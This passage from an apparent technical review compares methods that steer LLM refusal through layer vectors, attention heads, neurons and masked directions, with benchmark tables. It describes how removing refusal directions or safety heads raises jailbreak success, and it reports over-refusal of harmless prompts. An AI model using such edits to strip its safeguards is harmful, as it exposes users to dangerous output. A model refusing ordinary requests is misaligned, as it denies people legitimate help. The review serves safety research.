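| Qwen2.5-7B | 52 → 86 | 62 → 59 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 → 95 | 49 → 50 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35 → 54 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

Steering mostly preserved general ability. The only significant loss was on Qwen2.5-7B, where the directly trained vector cut the MMLU score by 29 points and the GSM8K score by 17. But with 500 questions per test, each score has a standard error of about two points, so a real loss of a few points could go undetected.

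The models also kept refusing most plain harmful requests. The largest drop in safety was 10 points, for the linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B.

The results were much worse with jailbreaks. Goyal and Daumé combined 25 jailbreak texts with 100 harmful requests and found that steering lowered the share of safe replies by 5 to 30 percentage points across all 20 pairings of model and method. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share fell by 19 to 30 points, a loss of between a third and just over half of the model's original resistance. An operator who tested only general ability and plain harmful requests would have missed this drop.

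Even partial orthogonalisation, which was built to protect true refusals, had this problem. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 43% to 100%. Safety fell by only 3 points on plain harmful requests but by 25 points on jailbreaks. The extra training examples of correct refusals didn't help much either. With the difference of means, Llama-3.1-8B lost 28 points with or without them.

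Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation based on where the activations lie. In their two-dimensional plot of activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests inside jailbreaks sat close to harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless-looking requests would then make it more likely to answer the jailbreaks too. A two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the activation, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it fits the pattern in the results.

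A second experiment tried to make models trust a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training, and the results were similar. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference of means raised accuracy on such questions from 35% to 52%, while accuracy without any document barely changed, from 49% to 48%. When the document was on a related topic but irrelevant to the question, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. On that last test, every method lowered every model's accuracy by between 10 and 25 points.

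These experiments used models with up to eight billion weights and jailbreaks from a public collection. An attacker who adapted the jailbreaks to a steered model might do better, so the losses could be larger than those measured.

### Choosing the layer

Most researchers choose a layer by trial. Arditi and colleagues tested a candidate vector from every layer at every template token that follows the request. They kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, while otherwise changing the model little. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) describes a similar sweep through three sizes of Llama 2, in which each trial adds a layer's vector only at that layer.

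Measuring how well each layer separates safe from unsafe prompts takes less compute, because it requires no generated text. Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026) did this for eight small language models in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*. At each layer, they used 500 prompts to find the direction that best separates the two classes relative to the spread within each, and they selected the layer with the highest AUC on 100 other prompts.

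The selected layer always scored within 0.015 of the best one, partly because many layers were nearly as good. In Llama-3.2-3B, on prompts about education, the AUC rose from 0.62 before the first layer to 0.98 at layer 9 and stayed at 0.98 or 0.99 through layer 28, the last. On a harder test of veiled hate speech, it peaked at 0.83 at layer 13 and never fell below 0.80 afterwards. An engineer can apparently place a probe at almost any layer in the second half of such a model.

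This doesn't establish where to steer. Ermellino and colleagues tried to show that their direction has a causal role by subtracting it from the activations of unsafe prompts and reclassifying them with the same probe. Nearly all the prompts changed to "safe", while random directions had almost no effect. But if the probe's score is w·h + b, subtracting α times the unit vector along w lowers the score by α times the length of w, so a large enough α must change the label whether or not the model uses that direction. To show a causal role, the test would need to examine the text the model writes.

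Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, did compare layers by the replies they led to, but they trained the chosen layers instead of steering them at run time. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. To pick the layers, they measured the cosine similarity between pairs of prompts and computed a gap at each layer:

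gap = (harmless–harmless similarity + harmful–harmful similarity) / 2 − harmless–harmful similarity

They chose the block, about a third of the model, in which this gap grew fastest. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, that block was layers 12 to 22. The next table shows the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts that the model answered on two tests, and its safety score on 100 harmful requests.

| Layers trained | Answers, XSTest | Answers, OR-Bench-Hard | Safety |
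|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0 | 26.5 | 96 |
| 1–11 | 82.7 | 61.9 | 96 |
| 12–22 | 95.1 | 77.0 | 96 |
| 23–32 | 80.9 | 56.0 | 97 |
| All 32 | 95.6 | 77.0 | 97 |

Training the middle third worked about as well as training the whole model, and clearly better than training either end. Chen and colleagues plotted the activations and found that harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful were visibly separate at layer 13 but overlapped more in later layers. Ermellino and colleagues found that separation declined little in Llama-3.2-3B, but weakened in the later layers of several of their other models. Their probes had the broader task of separating safe prompts in general from unsafe ones. For a chemistry homework service, it matters more to distinguish harmful prompts from those that only sound harmful, which favours the middle layers. However, a training result doesn't establish where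 a fixed vector works best, because training can adjust a whole block of layers to each other.

### The case for whole layers

Removing a single vector can achieve much of what training does. Chen and colleagues compared their training method with two runtime methods, one of which, Surgical, removes a single false-refusal direction. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, Surgical raised the share of OR-Bench-Hard prompts answered from 26% to 68% and lowered safety by only one point, while the training method raised the share to 77%. On Gemma-7B, Surgical raised the share less, from 62% to 67%, and safety fell by three points.

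The other runtime method, SCANS, steers the layers it identifies as critical for safety. It helped on Llama-2-7B-Chat, but on Gemma-7B it reduced the share of XSTest prompts answered from 70% to 56%. So although layer steering is easy to set up on a new model, an operator can't assume it will work.

Joad and colleagues needed only 32 prompts of each kind to estimate a direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector takes up 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number, a sixteenth of the KV cache for a single token. Searching 32 layers and five token positions means testing only 160 candidates, compared with the model's 458,752 neurons. However, the steering strength, α, needs tuning for each model. With directions of length 1, Joad and colleagues used α = 100 for Gemma-2-9B but 2.5 for Llama-3-8B.

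Engineers can also build a layer vector without knowing which heads or neurons matter. The residual stream at layer 15 contains the summed output of every head and neuron in the layers before it, so the difference of means captures their joint contribution. When Joad and colleagues built steering vectors from SAE features instead, they had to choose how many to include. Ten worked best; smaller sets gave unstable results and larger ones added noise. The resulting vectors had much the same effect on refusal as vectors built from whole activations.

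Because vectors are so easy to make, a service could keep one for each user. *Inference-Time Personalized Safety Control via Paired Difference-in-Means Intervention* proposes this for people who want to avoid particular kinds of content, and reports that several open models produced less of it with minimal impact on helpfulness. However, helpfulness is a check on general specificity, and the models that Goyal and Daumé steered became easier to jailbreak even though they mostly passed such checks.

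## What does acting on selected attention heads achieve?

A steering vector for a whole layer includes the output of every earlier attention head, even those unrelated to refusal. If a few dozen of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B account for most refusals of weapons requests, an engineer could act on only those heads.

### Scaling and shifting a head's output

A head adds Wz to the residual stream, where z is its weighted average of value vectors (128 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B) and W is its slice of the output matrix. To scale the head by a factor α, an engineer can multiply either the activation or the weights, because

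W(αz) = (αW)z

Multiplying a head's output by a factor α scales its contribution to the residual stream. A factor of 2 doubles the contribution, 0 removes it, and a negative factor reverses it. The stream changes by (α − 1)Wz, where Wz is the head's original contribution, so the edit is larger when the head contributes more. Doubling a head that contributes strongly on weapons requests and weakly on homework would mostly affect the weapons requests, whereas a fixed steering vector adds the same vector to both.

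Shifting adds a fixed vector s to z, which changes the stream by Ws. This amounts to a steering vector with less freedom, because the 128 columns of W reach only a 128-dimensional part of the stream. (An engineer could go finer still and shift only one of the head's 128 numbers.) *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early method for making a model's answers more truthful, works this way. It replaces z in each selected head with

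z + α · σ · θ

where θ is the direction associated with truthful statements in that head and σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. Including σ lets one value of α suit heads whose outputs differ in size. The other heads receive no shift, which is meant to make the method less intrusive.

### Scores for choosing heads

*Inference-Time Intervention* trains a probe on each head's output, ranks the heads by their probes' accuracy on held-out examples, and shifts the outputs of the top K. High accuracy shows that a head's output contains the relevant information, but later layers may not use it.

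Removing the head is a more direct test. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) introduced a score called Ships, which Yu and colleagues write as

Ships(h) = average over harmful prompts of max(0, P(refusal) − P(refusal without head h))

If a model refuses a prompt with probability 0.9, but only 0.4 without the head, that prompt contributes 0.5 to the average. If removing the head makes refusal more likely, the prompt contributes zero, so the score can't find heads that make refusal less likely. The score is also slow to compute, because scoring 1,024 heads on 100 prompts takes more than 100,000 passes through the model. Probes need only one pass per prompt to get the activations for every head.

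*On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* reports that removing the top-ranked head raised the attack success rate to 0.72. Because heads may work together, it also describes a search called Sahara, which builds a group by repeatedly adding the head that most increases the combined effect.

A third kind of score measures how far a head's output points towards refusal. Chu, Sun and Weng (2026), in *From Detection to Refusal*, compute a refusal direction as the difference of means between refusals and helpful replies, then take the dot product of each head's average output with that direction. This requires no ablation, but it captures only the head's direct contribution, so a head that causes a refusal by passing information to later heads could score close to zero.

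### Strengthening the heads that lead to refusal

Chu and colleagues therefore use a separate score to find heads that respond to harmful words in the prompt. They wrote 51 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that differ by a word or so, such as "bomb" in one and "model" in the other. For each head, they measured the attention from the prompt's last token to the differing word, and subtracted the value for the harmless prompt from the value for the harmful one. The heads with the highest scores are "harmful detection heads", and those whose outputs align best with the refusal direction are "refusal heads".

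The third part of their account is "safety neurons", which they find by projecting each MLP neuron's output onto the refusal direction. An MLP neuron processes one token position at a time, so it can respond to a harmful word elsewhere in the prompt only if attention has already moved that information to its position.

The choice of refusal heads was fairly stable when Chu and colleagues repeated the selection on random samples of 80% of the pairs. On average, two of the resulting sets shared 79% to 97% of their combined heads, depending on the model.

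They then doubled the output of the top 3% of heads of each kind and, in some models, multiplied the output of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5. In Llama-3-8B, that is about 31 heads of each kind and 4,600 neurons. The final version stores these factors in the weights, so it is a permanent edit equivalent to constant scaling at runtime.

The table gives percentages before and after this edit. Chu and colleagues optimised the automated attack against the edited models themselves, and Llama Guard classified the replies. The harmless prompts come from OR-Bench and only sound harmful.

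| Model | Safe replies under attack | Refusals of harmless prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77 → 98 | 39 → 45 | 67 → 63 |
| Llama-2-7B | 53 → 87 | 69 → 64 | 48 → 44 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 → 62 | 32 → 48 | 59 → 56 |
| Guanaco-7B | 10 → 18 | 20 → 26 | 34 → 34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30 → 70 | 19 → 28 | 74 → 71 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53 → 83 | 26 → 36 | 73 → 69 |

(For Qwen3-4B, the paper gives 89% in one place and 83% in another. Its stated average of 69.7% fits the lower figure.)

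Safety improved in every model, but over-refusal rose in five of the six. Chu and colleagues describe these increases as modest, yet Mistral refused about 50% more harmless prompts than before. Their measurements suggest why. In Qwen3-4B, the refusal heads' output along the refusal direction averaged 0.98 on harmful prompts, 0.36 on harmless prompts that sound harmful, and 0.26 on neutral ones. Doubling the heads' output widens the gaps between these groups, but it also raises the average for harmless prompts that sound harmful to about 0.71. If later layers trigger a refusal at a roughly fixed level, more harmless prompts will reach it. School mathematics problems should be less prone to over-refusal, because the heads' output on GSM8K problems was slightly negative.

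Chu and colleagues report that general ability fell by an average of 1.7 points across four tests, though the scores they list give an average drop of 2.0 points. The drops were uneven, and Qwen2.5-7B lost almost 8 points on a test of physical common sense.

Adding the refusal direction to the whole residual stream raised the share of safe replies under attack from 62% to 83%, averaged across three models, while scaling heads and neurons raised it to 98%. The comparison covers only safety, so it can't establish which method is more precise, because the models might have refused fewer harmless prompts when the direction was added.

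Scaling also works only within a narrow range. Scaling the top 3% of heads by a factor of three instead of two cut the share of safe replies from 85% to 5% in Llama-2-7B and from 94% to 9% in Qwen3-4B. The models as a whole were probably breaking down, since tripling only the detection heads was enough to cut Qwen3-4B's MMLU score from 70% to 43%. An operator who raises the factor to make a model slightly safer could therefore make it much less safe.

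The best combination varied between tests. In Qwen2.5-7B, doubling both kinds of head raised the share of safe replies from 27% to 56% against attacks prepared for the original model, while strengthening the neurons alone raised it to 88%. In Llama-3-8B, strengthening the heads alone produced 89% safe replies against a stronger attack, and also strengthening the neurons reduced this to 27%.

### Turning down heads that cause over-refusal

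A chemistry homework service may need the opposite edit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, looked for heads that cause a model to refuse questions such as how to kill a computer process. They had GPT-4o write pairs of questions with the same verb and structure, one about a harmless object ("kill a process") and one about a person ("kill someone"). Each head's score is

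S = attention to the harmless noun − attention to the harmful noun

averaged over the pairs and measured from the last token of the prompt. Wang and colleagues interpret a high score as a sign that the head wrongly links harmless objects to refusal. But the score doesn't measure refusal, and a high-scoring head might instead help the model recognise that the target is only a process. The case for their interpretation has to come from what happens when they turn the heads down.

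Their full system acts when the model's first token looks like the start of a refusal. It scales the selected heads while the model produces that token, and for the whole reply it combines the model's scores with those from a second run under a strict safety prompt. In a Llama-3-8B they had fine-tuned for safety, the system raised the share of harmless but alarming prompts answered from 79% to 99% on XSTest and from 59% to 86% on OR-Bench, but lowered the share of harmful requests handled safely from 93% to 90%. SCANS, the layer-steering method with mixed results in Chen and colleagues' tests, also reached 86% on OR-Bench, but it reached only 84% on XSTest and handled 88% of harmful requests safely.

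The heads account for only part of this gain. When they were turned down without the second run, the model answered 92% of XSTest prompts but only 70% of prompts in OKTest, another over-refusal test. The fine-tuned model answered 85% of OKTest prompts with no intervention, and the full system answered 96%.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the choice of heads matters by comparing their top 64 heads with the next 64 and with safety heads found using the method from the 2024 paper that introduced Ships. The results below are percentages.

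| Heads changed | Scaling factor | Over-refusal | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 52 | 99 |
| Top 64 | −0.2 | 13 | 88 |
| Top 64 | −0.5 | 11 | 85 |
| Next 64 | −0.5 | 34 | 96 |
| Next 64 | −1.3 | 27 | 87 |
| General safety heads | −0.5 | 21 | 68 |
| General safety heads | −0.6 | 9 | 45 |

When safety was similar, at about 87%, changing the top 64 heads left half as much over-refusal as changing the next 64. Turning down the general safety heads also reduced over-refusal, but mostly by making the model less safe. The score therefore identifies heads that offer a better trade-off between safety and over-refusal. However, every factor in the comparison is negative, so the edits reversed the heads' outputs instead of just reducing them. The comparison includes no result for a factor of 0, which would show whether removing the heads is enough.

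Wang and colleagues also ran the full system with their lowest-ranked heads instead of the highest-ranked ones. Llama-3-8B still answered 95% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 99% for the highest-ranked heads, but its safety score on the harmful prompts fell from 84% to 49%. The lowest-ranked heads are probably the ones that attend most to a noun when it is harmful, so they aren't a neutral control. Turning them down would make the model worse at recognising danger, which would explain the lower safety score.

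The system worked best when Wang and colleagues computed the scores from only two examples, and it got steadily worse with 20, 40 and 60. They attribute this to noise and ambiguous prompts in the larger sets. But the result is harder to reconcile with their account, because if the score measured a real property of each head, averaging over more examples should normally make it more reliable. In the method's favour, it selected similar heads from separate sets of prompts, and two selections of 64 heads shared about two thirds of their combined members.

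### Where the refusal is written

Attention heads may carry information about harm without producing the refusal. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* on 18 base models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and their chat-trained versions. They trained probes on the output of each attention and MLP block to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. In all 36 models, the probes did better on average with attention outputs than with MLP outputs, and the difference was largest in the early layers.

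To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream into vocabulary scores before and after each block and calculated

refusal evidence = log Σ exp(scores of refusing tokens) − log Σ exp(scores of complying tokens)

Weng and colleagues measured each block's contribution as the average change in this quantity on harmful prompts minus the average change on harmless ones. The MLP blocks together contributed more than the attention blocks in every chat-trained model. Chat training increased the MLP contribution in all 18 pairs but did not systematically improve the probes' accuracy. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the positive MLP contribution before chat training and 64% afterwards.

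Weng and colleagues then checked whether the MLP blocks depend on the attention blocks. They ran a harmless prompt but replaced the attention outputs in several layers with those from a matching harmful prompt, which pushed the model towards refusing. They repeated this while holding some later MLP outputs at their original values. If attention produced the refusal directly, fixing the MLP outputs would make little difference.

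Restoring the MLP outputs to their original values removed most of the effect of replacing the attention outputs in three of four models. Gemma4-12B refused 14 of 100 harmless prompts normally, 58 with the attention outputs replaced, and 16 when the MLP outputs were also restored. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 11, 39 and 14. By the refusal-evidence measure, restoring the MLP outputs removed 82% of the effect in Gemma4-12B, 65% in Qwen3-8B and 64% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 19% in Qwen3.5-9B. In a separate test on three of the models, restoring later attention outputs at the same layers removed at most 19% of the effect and sometimes increased it.

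So in most of these models, attention mainly supplies a signal that later MLP blocks turn into a refusal. Intervening on heads can still work, because a stronger signal can produce more refusals, as Chu and colleagues found. But the result depends on how the later blocks respond, which may help explain why the best combination of heads and neurons differed between models. These experiments replaced the output of whole attention blocks, so a few heads might still produce refusals directly, as the projection scores suggest, even if the block as a whole contributes little.

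Separating the harm signal in attention from the refusal writing in the MLP blocks also helps diagnose jailbreaks. Weng and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken both, while others leave more of the harm signal intact but still result in little refusal writing. Strengthening detection heads seems more promising against the second kind because there is more signal to amplify.

The method used the attention and MLP measurements to choose a reminder to add to the prompt, such as one that stresses safety or one that encourages helpfulness, without editing any head. The test used eight models, with jailbreaks that had mostly worked before and harmless prompts that the models had mostly refused. The attack success rate fell from 96% to 35%, and the refusal rate on the harmless prompts fell from 89% to 56%. The average error, which also counts refusals of ordinary requests, was 30% with both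 measurements, 35% with MLP alone and 38% with attention alone. Reading attention outputs to choose a reminder is therefore a practical alternative to scaling heads, although the models still refused more than half of the harmless prompts in this difficult set.

### When other heads compensate

The main objection to acting on a few heads is that a network can often do without them. Suppose two heads both detect requests for toxic agents and either one is enough to cause a refusal. Removing only one changes nothing, so each gets a Ships score of zero, although removing both would stop the refusal. A search that adds one head at a time can also miss the pair, because neither looks useful at the first step. When an output is missing, later blocks can also increase their own output, which researchers call self-repair.

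*Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) lists self-repair, in which the rest of the network compensates for removed heads, among the limits of its method. The paper studies reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In several poorly aligned ones, a probe detected a strong tendency to refuse throughout the reasoning, then a sharp drop at the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues passed each head's output through the probe separately and found a small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that reduced the tendency to refuse. Removing 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. The network evidently did not compensate fully, since the models would otherwise have kept complying.

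Chu and colleagues found similar evidence and included a control. Removing detection heads sharply reduced the refusal heads' output in all six models, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heads hardly changed it. The random removals may have had little effect because the network compensated, or because most heads have nothing to do with refusal. Either way, other heads didn't fully replace the detection heads.

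A gentler test suggests that most of the signal reaches the refusal heads by routes other than the detection heads. Chu and colleagues left every head in place but gave the detection heads the outputs they would have had on a neutral prompt. This closed between 20% and 35% of the gap in the refusal heads' output between harmful and neutral prompts in five models, but less than 1% in Llama-3-8B. Yet doubling the detection heads still raised Llama-3-8B's share of safe replies under attack from 72% to 97%, so a head can be a useful place to add a signal even when the model doesn't normally rely on it.

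Compensation is therefore a bigger problem when turning heads down than when turning them up. An engineer who wants fewer refusals has to weaken every important route, which might be one reason Wang and colleagues reversed the outputs of their heads. But removing more heads can make text generation collapse, so Yin and colleagues removed at most 3% when they generated text.

They also point out that one head's output can serve several tasks at once and that existing serving software doesn't support this kind of edit. They recommend fine-tuning instead. Training on 700 examples, chosen for the largest drop in the probe's refusal score, reduced the success rate of attacks on two models from 19–38% to 3–6% and lowered scores on reasoning tests by about a point or less.

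Fine-tuning can make a selection of heads out of date. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* found that models fine-tuned from the same base share some of their safety heads, which suggests a selection may remain partly valid after an update. Chu and colleagues haven't tested how their heads and neurons change with further training, so an operator would need to repeat the selection and the over-refusal tests for each new version of the model.

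## Does acting on single neurons, dimensions or learned features give finer control?

An attention head in Llama-3.1-8B produces 128 numbers for each token, which may not all have the same function. Instead of changing a whole head, an engineer can change a single number, such as a neuron's activation, one dimension of a block's output or the strength of an SAE feature. This gives finer control only if that number tracks the behaviour, and the engineer has to find it among hundreds of thousands of candidates.

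### Steering one number instead of a vector

Much of a transformer's work consists of multiplying an activation vector x by a weight matrix W. The result is a sum over the columns of the matrix:

y = Wx = Σ xᵢWᵢ

where xᵢ is one number in x and Wᵢ is the matching column of W. Suppose x = (2, 1) and the columns are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1). Then y = 2 × (1, 0, 2) + 1 × (0, 3, 1) = (2, 3, 5). Doubling the first number in x gives (4, 3, 9). The first column now counts twice as much, and the second column contributes exactly what it did before.

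A team led by Nanyang Technological University in Singapore built a steering method, AUSteer, on this sum. They argue in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* that different columns push the model towards different output words. If so, a method that changes every number in x would strengthen helpful and unhelpful columns together.

The test used Llama-2-7B-Chat and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It compared changing one number at a time in the output of one attention head in layer 27 with two methods that change all 128 numbers. *Inference-Time Intervention* shifts the head's output by a fixed vector, while SADI scales the output according to the input.

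| Change to the head | Accuracy on BoolQ (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.52 |
| All 128 numbers, fixed shift | 71.56 |
| All 128 numbers, SADI | 73.70 |
| Number 84 only | 74.53 |

Changing four helpful numbers together raised accuracy further, but also changing two unhelpful ones lowered it. So the numbers inside one head have different effects.

The single number's lead over SADI is less certain. It amounts to about 27 of 3,270 questions, roughly one standard error, and number 84 was the best of the 32 the team tried. In the team's example, raising it made the word "yes" more likely and "no" less likely. On a yes-or-no test, this raises accuracy whenever the model outputs "no" too often, even if its comprehension of the questions has not improved.

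### Choosing the numbers and their strength

To pick numbers across the whole model, AUSteer uses pairs of examples, one with a good answer and one with a bad answer. For number i and pair j, it computes the difference

mᵢʲ = xᵢʲ(good) − xᵢʲ(bad)

and then counts how often the difference is positive and how often it is negative:

rᵢ⁺ = share of pairs with mᵢʲ > 0,  rᵢ⁻ = share of pairs with mᵢʲ < 0

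The score is the larger of the two shares, sᵢ = max(rᵢ⁺, rᵢ⁻). A number that is higher for the good answer in 900 of 1,000 pairs scores 0.9, while one with huge differences that go either way equally often scores about 0.5. The score doesn't depend on the size of the differences, so it is comparable between early layers and late ones, where activations tend to be larger.

Llama-2-7B has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 such dimensions, so some will score well by chance. If all of them were unrelated to the task and varied independently, the highest score would be about 0.57 with 1,000 pairs and about 0.72 with 100. The team used up to 1,000 pairs per task and found that 300 to 500 worked about as well.

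AUSteer then scales each selected number in proportion to its current value:

x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + γᵢxᵢ

where γᵢ is α · rᵢ⁺ if the number is usually higher for good answers and −α · rᵢ⁻ otherwise. The team searched for α between 1 and 100 and settled on values from 8 to 100, depending on the model and task. With α = 50 and a share of 0.9, the method multiplies a number by 46 or by −44. It changes few numbers, but it changes each of them enormously, so the count of edited units is a poor measure of how much an intervention disturbs the model.

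### More dimensions, less accuracy

AUSteer did well on five tests of common sense and school mathematics. Scaling at most 100 dimensions of the MLP outputs raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 61.3% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 59.5% for SADI. On Gemma-2-9B it raised accuracy from 78.2% to 84.0%, compared with 82.1% for SADI. Scaling randomly chosen dimensions of Gemma gave only 79.1%, so most of the gain came from the selection. (These units are dimensions of a block's output, not neurons in the sense of hidden units.)

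The team also varied the number of dimensions on COPA, a test in which the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat:

| Dimensions scaled | Accuracy on COPA (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70.8 |
| Under 100 | 82.8 |
| 200 | 77.2 |
| 500 | 73.2 |
| 1,000 | 70.8 |
| 5,000 | 70.4 |
| 10,000 | 70.4 |

The whole gain disappears by 1,000 dimensions. A cautious reading of the last two rows is that broad steering no longer helped. The team takes them as evidence that it does harm, but the 0.4-point difference is two questions out of 500.

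The table also doesn't show that changing thousands of numbers is always useless. On the same model and test, adding one fixed vector to all 4,096 dimensions of a layer scored 75.2%, and SADI scored 78.8%. The version of AUSteer that works inside attention heads scored only 75.4%, about the same as the fixed vector and below both SADI and the method from *Inference-Time Intervention* (77.2%). The fall in the table may therefore be due more to scaling each number by a large factor, which probably becomes destructive when applied widely, than to the number of dimensions changed.

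Only one of the seven tasks concerns safety. It uses prompts that tend to draw toxic replies, and an automatic classifier measures how often steering avoids them. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AUSteer scored just over 89%, compared with 86% for SADI. The test doesn't include jailbreaks or harmless requests that sound harmful, the cases a chemistry homework service would most need tested.

The team also tuned the settings separately for each task. The best number of dimensions ranged from 2 to 100, and the tasks had very few dimensions in common. A service receives a mix of requests, so it would need either one compromise setting or a reliable way to identify each request's task.

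### Editing growing shares of a layer

Safety experiments measure refusals directly. *NeuronTune* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) begins by testing granularity on Llama-3.1-8B. It applies DINM, an existing method that rewrites weights in one layer to make harmful answers less likely, to smaller and smaller shares of that layer's weights. The edits are permanent, but they test the same idea as a finer runtime intervention.

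The table shows how often the model refused harmful questions inside jailbreaks (from the SafeEdit test) and ordinary instructions (from the Alpaca collection), as percentages. The first row is the unedited model, and the other rows show the model after editing.

| Share of the layer edited | Refusals of jailbreaks | Refusals of ordinary instructions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 64 |
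| 5 | 43 | 4 | 62 |
| 10 | 82 | 42 | 60 |
| 20 | 99 | 86 | 60 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 100 | 98 | 0 |

Pan and colleagues conclude that coarse edits force a compromise between safety and usefulness. The results support this, but they don't isolate the effect of granularity, because an edit to 5% of the weights is smaller in total as well as narrower. A smaller edit should cause fewer refusals, both correct and wrong. A fairer test would strengthen the narrow edit until it refused 82% of jailbreaks, then check whether it also refused 42% of ordinary instructions.

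### Scaling selected neurons

NeuronTune itself scales individual MLP neurons. To find the ones that matter for safety, Pan and colleagues run a harmful question with and without a jailbreak around it and record each neuron's activation in both cases. They then move one neuron's activation gradually from its value without the jailbreak, a, to its value with it, b, and add up how strongly the change affects the probability P of a safe reply:

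C = (b − a) × ∫₀¹ P′(a + t(b − a)) dt

where P′ is the rate at which P changes with the activation. If the activation rises from 1 to 3 and each unit of increase adds 0.05 to the probability of a safe reply, the neuron scores 2 × 0.05 = 0.1. They find "utility neurons" in a similar way, using good replies to harmless questions.

An optimiser then learns a scaling factor for each selected neuron, with the model's weights frozen. It uses one loss for safe replies and another for useful ones. If a neuron is in both groups, the two losses push its factor in different directions, and the factor usually ends up near 1, which leaves the neuron almost unchanged.

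Pan and colleagues compared NeuronTune with DINM, SCANS (a layer-steering method) and CAVGAN (a defence that uses the boundary between a model's safe and unsafe activations). Each table cell gives the percentage of jailbreaks refused, then the percentage of ordinary instructions refused.

| Model | No defence | DINM | SCANS | CAVGAN | NeuronTune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 39 / 1 | 91 / 41 | 98 / 1 | 84 / 20 | 92 / 1 |
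| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 / 2 | 43 / 4 | 99 / 0 | 31 / 3 | 50 / 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15 / 3 | 92 / 57 | 36 / 0 | 41 / 13 | 53 / 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15 / 2 | 46 / 6 | 45 / 3 | 59 / 11 | 65 / 4 |

SCANS had a higher refusal rate than NeuronTune on both Llama models, but its text was poor. On Llama-3.1-8B, the entropy of its replies to jailbreaks, a measure of how varied the wording is, fell from 6.8 bits to 1.5, which suggests heavy repetition. Its MMLU score fell from 64% to 39%. NeuronTune kept the entropy at 5.3 bits and MMLU at 61%. A classifier that looks only for harmful content can count garbled text as a safe reply, so a high refusal rate means little without a check on text quality.

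NeuronTune's low rates of wrong refusal are also limited evidence, because they were measured on Alpaca, which consists of everyday instructions. The unprotected models refused at most 3% of these. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a pupil asking why chlorine is poisonous, would be a harder test. NeuronTune had almost no advantage on two further pairs of datasets. Pan and colleagues combine refusals and text variety into one score. On Llama-3.1-8B, NeuronTune scored 0.822 on one pair and 0.84 on medical questions, against 0.818 and 0.83 for the unprotected model.

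The number of neurons edited is itself a control. With 500 utility neurons, increasing the number of safety neurons from 500 to 2,000 raised refusals of jailbreaks from 41% to 84%. It also raised refusals of ordinary instructions from 1% to 7% and cut the entropy of replies to jailbreaks from 5.3 bits to 3.3. Editing more neurons therefore brought back the trade-off that finer control was supposed to avoid, though in a milder form than DINM's.

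### Using a twentieth of the residual stream

Another way to make a steering vector finer is to leave most of it out. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, collect activations for harmful and harmless prompts at the last token and find the direction along which they vary most. They keep only the 5% of its dimensions with the largest values, which in a 4,096-wide stream is about 205, and set the rest to zero. The edit is

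h′ = h + α(d ⊙ m)

where d is the direction, m is a mask of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies the two number by number.

The next table covers seven models. An attack counts as blocked unless a judge model gives the reply the highest rating for harmful compliance. The win rate is how often a judge prefers the defended model's replies to ordinary instructions over the undefended model's, so 50% means no change. The last column gives the same two figures for whichever of six text-based defences blocked the most attacks. These defences include rewording the prompt and combining the replies to several altered copies of it.

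| Model | Attacks blocked (%) | Win rate (%) | Best rival: blocked / win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 53.2 → 79.6 | 52.2 | 75.5 / 36.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.3 → 95.5 | 51.6 | 81.9 / 32.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68.9 → 99.4 | 53.0 | 88.1 / 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1 → 78.0 | 51.9 | 86.6 / 26.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5 → 78.1 | 47.4 | 79.4 / 33.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 61.4 → 100 | 53.5 | 88.2 / 35.1 |
| Qwen-2-72B | 62.7 → 93.9 | 52.8 | 72.3 / 30.4 |

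(The paper also lists Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5-7B, but their published results are almost identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.)

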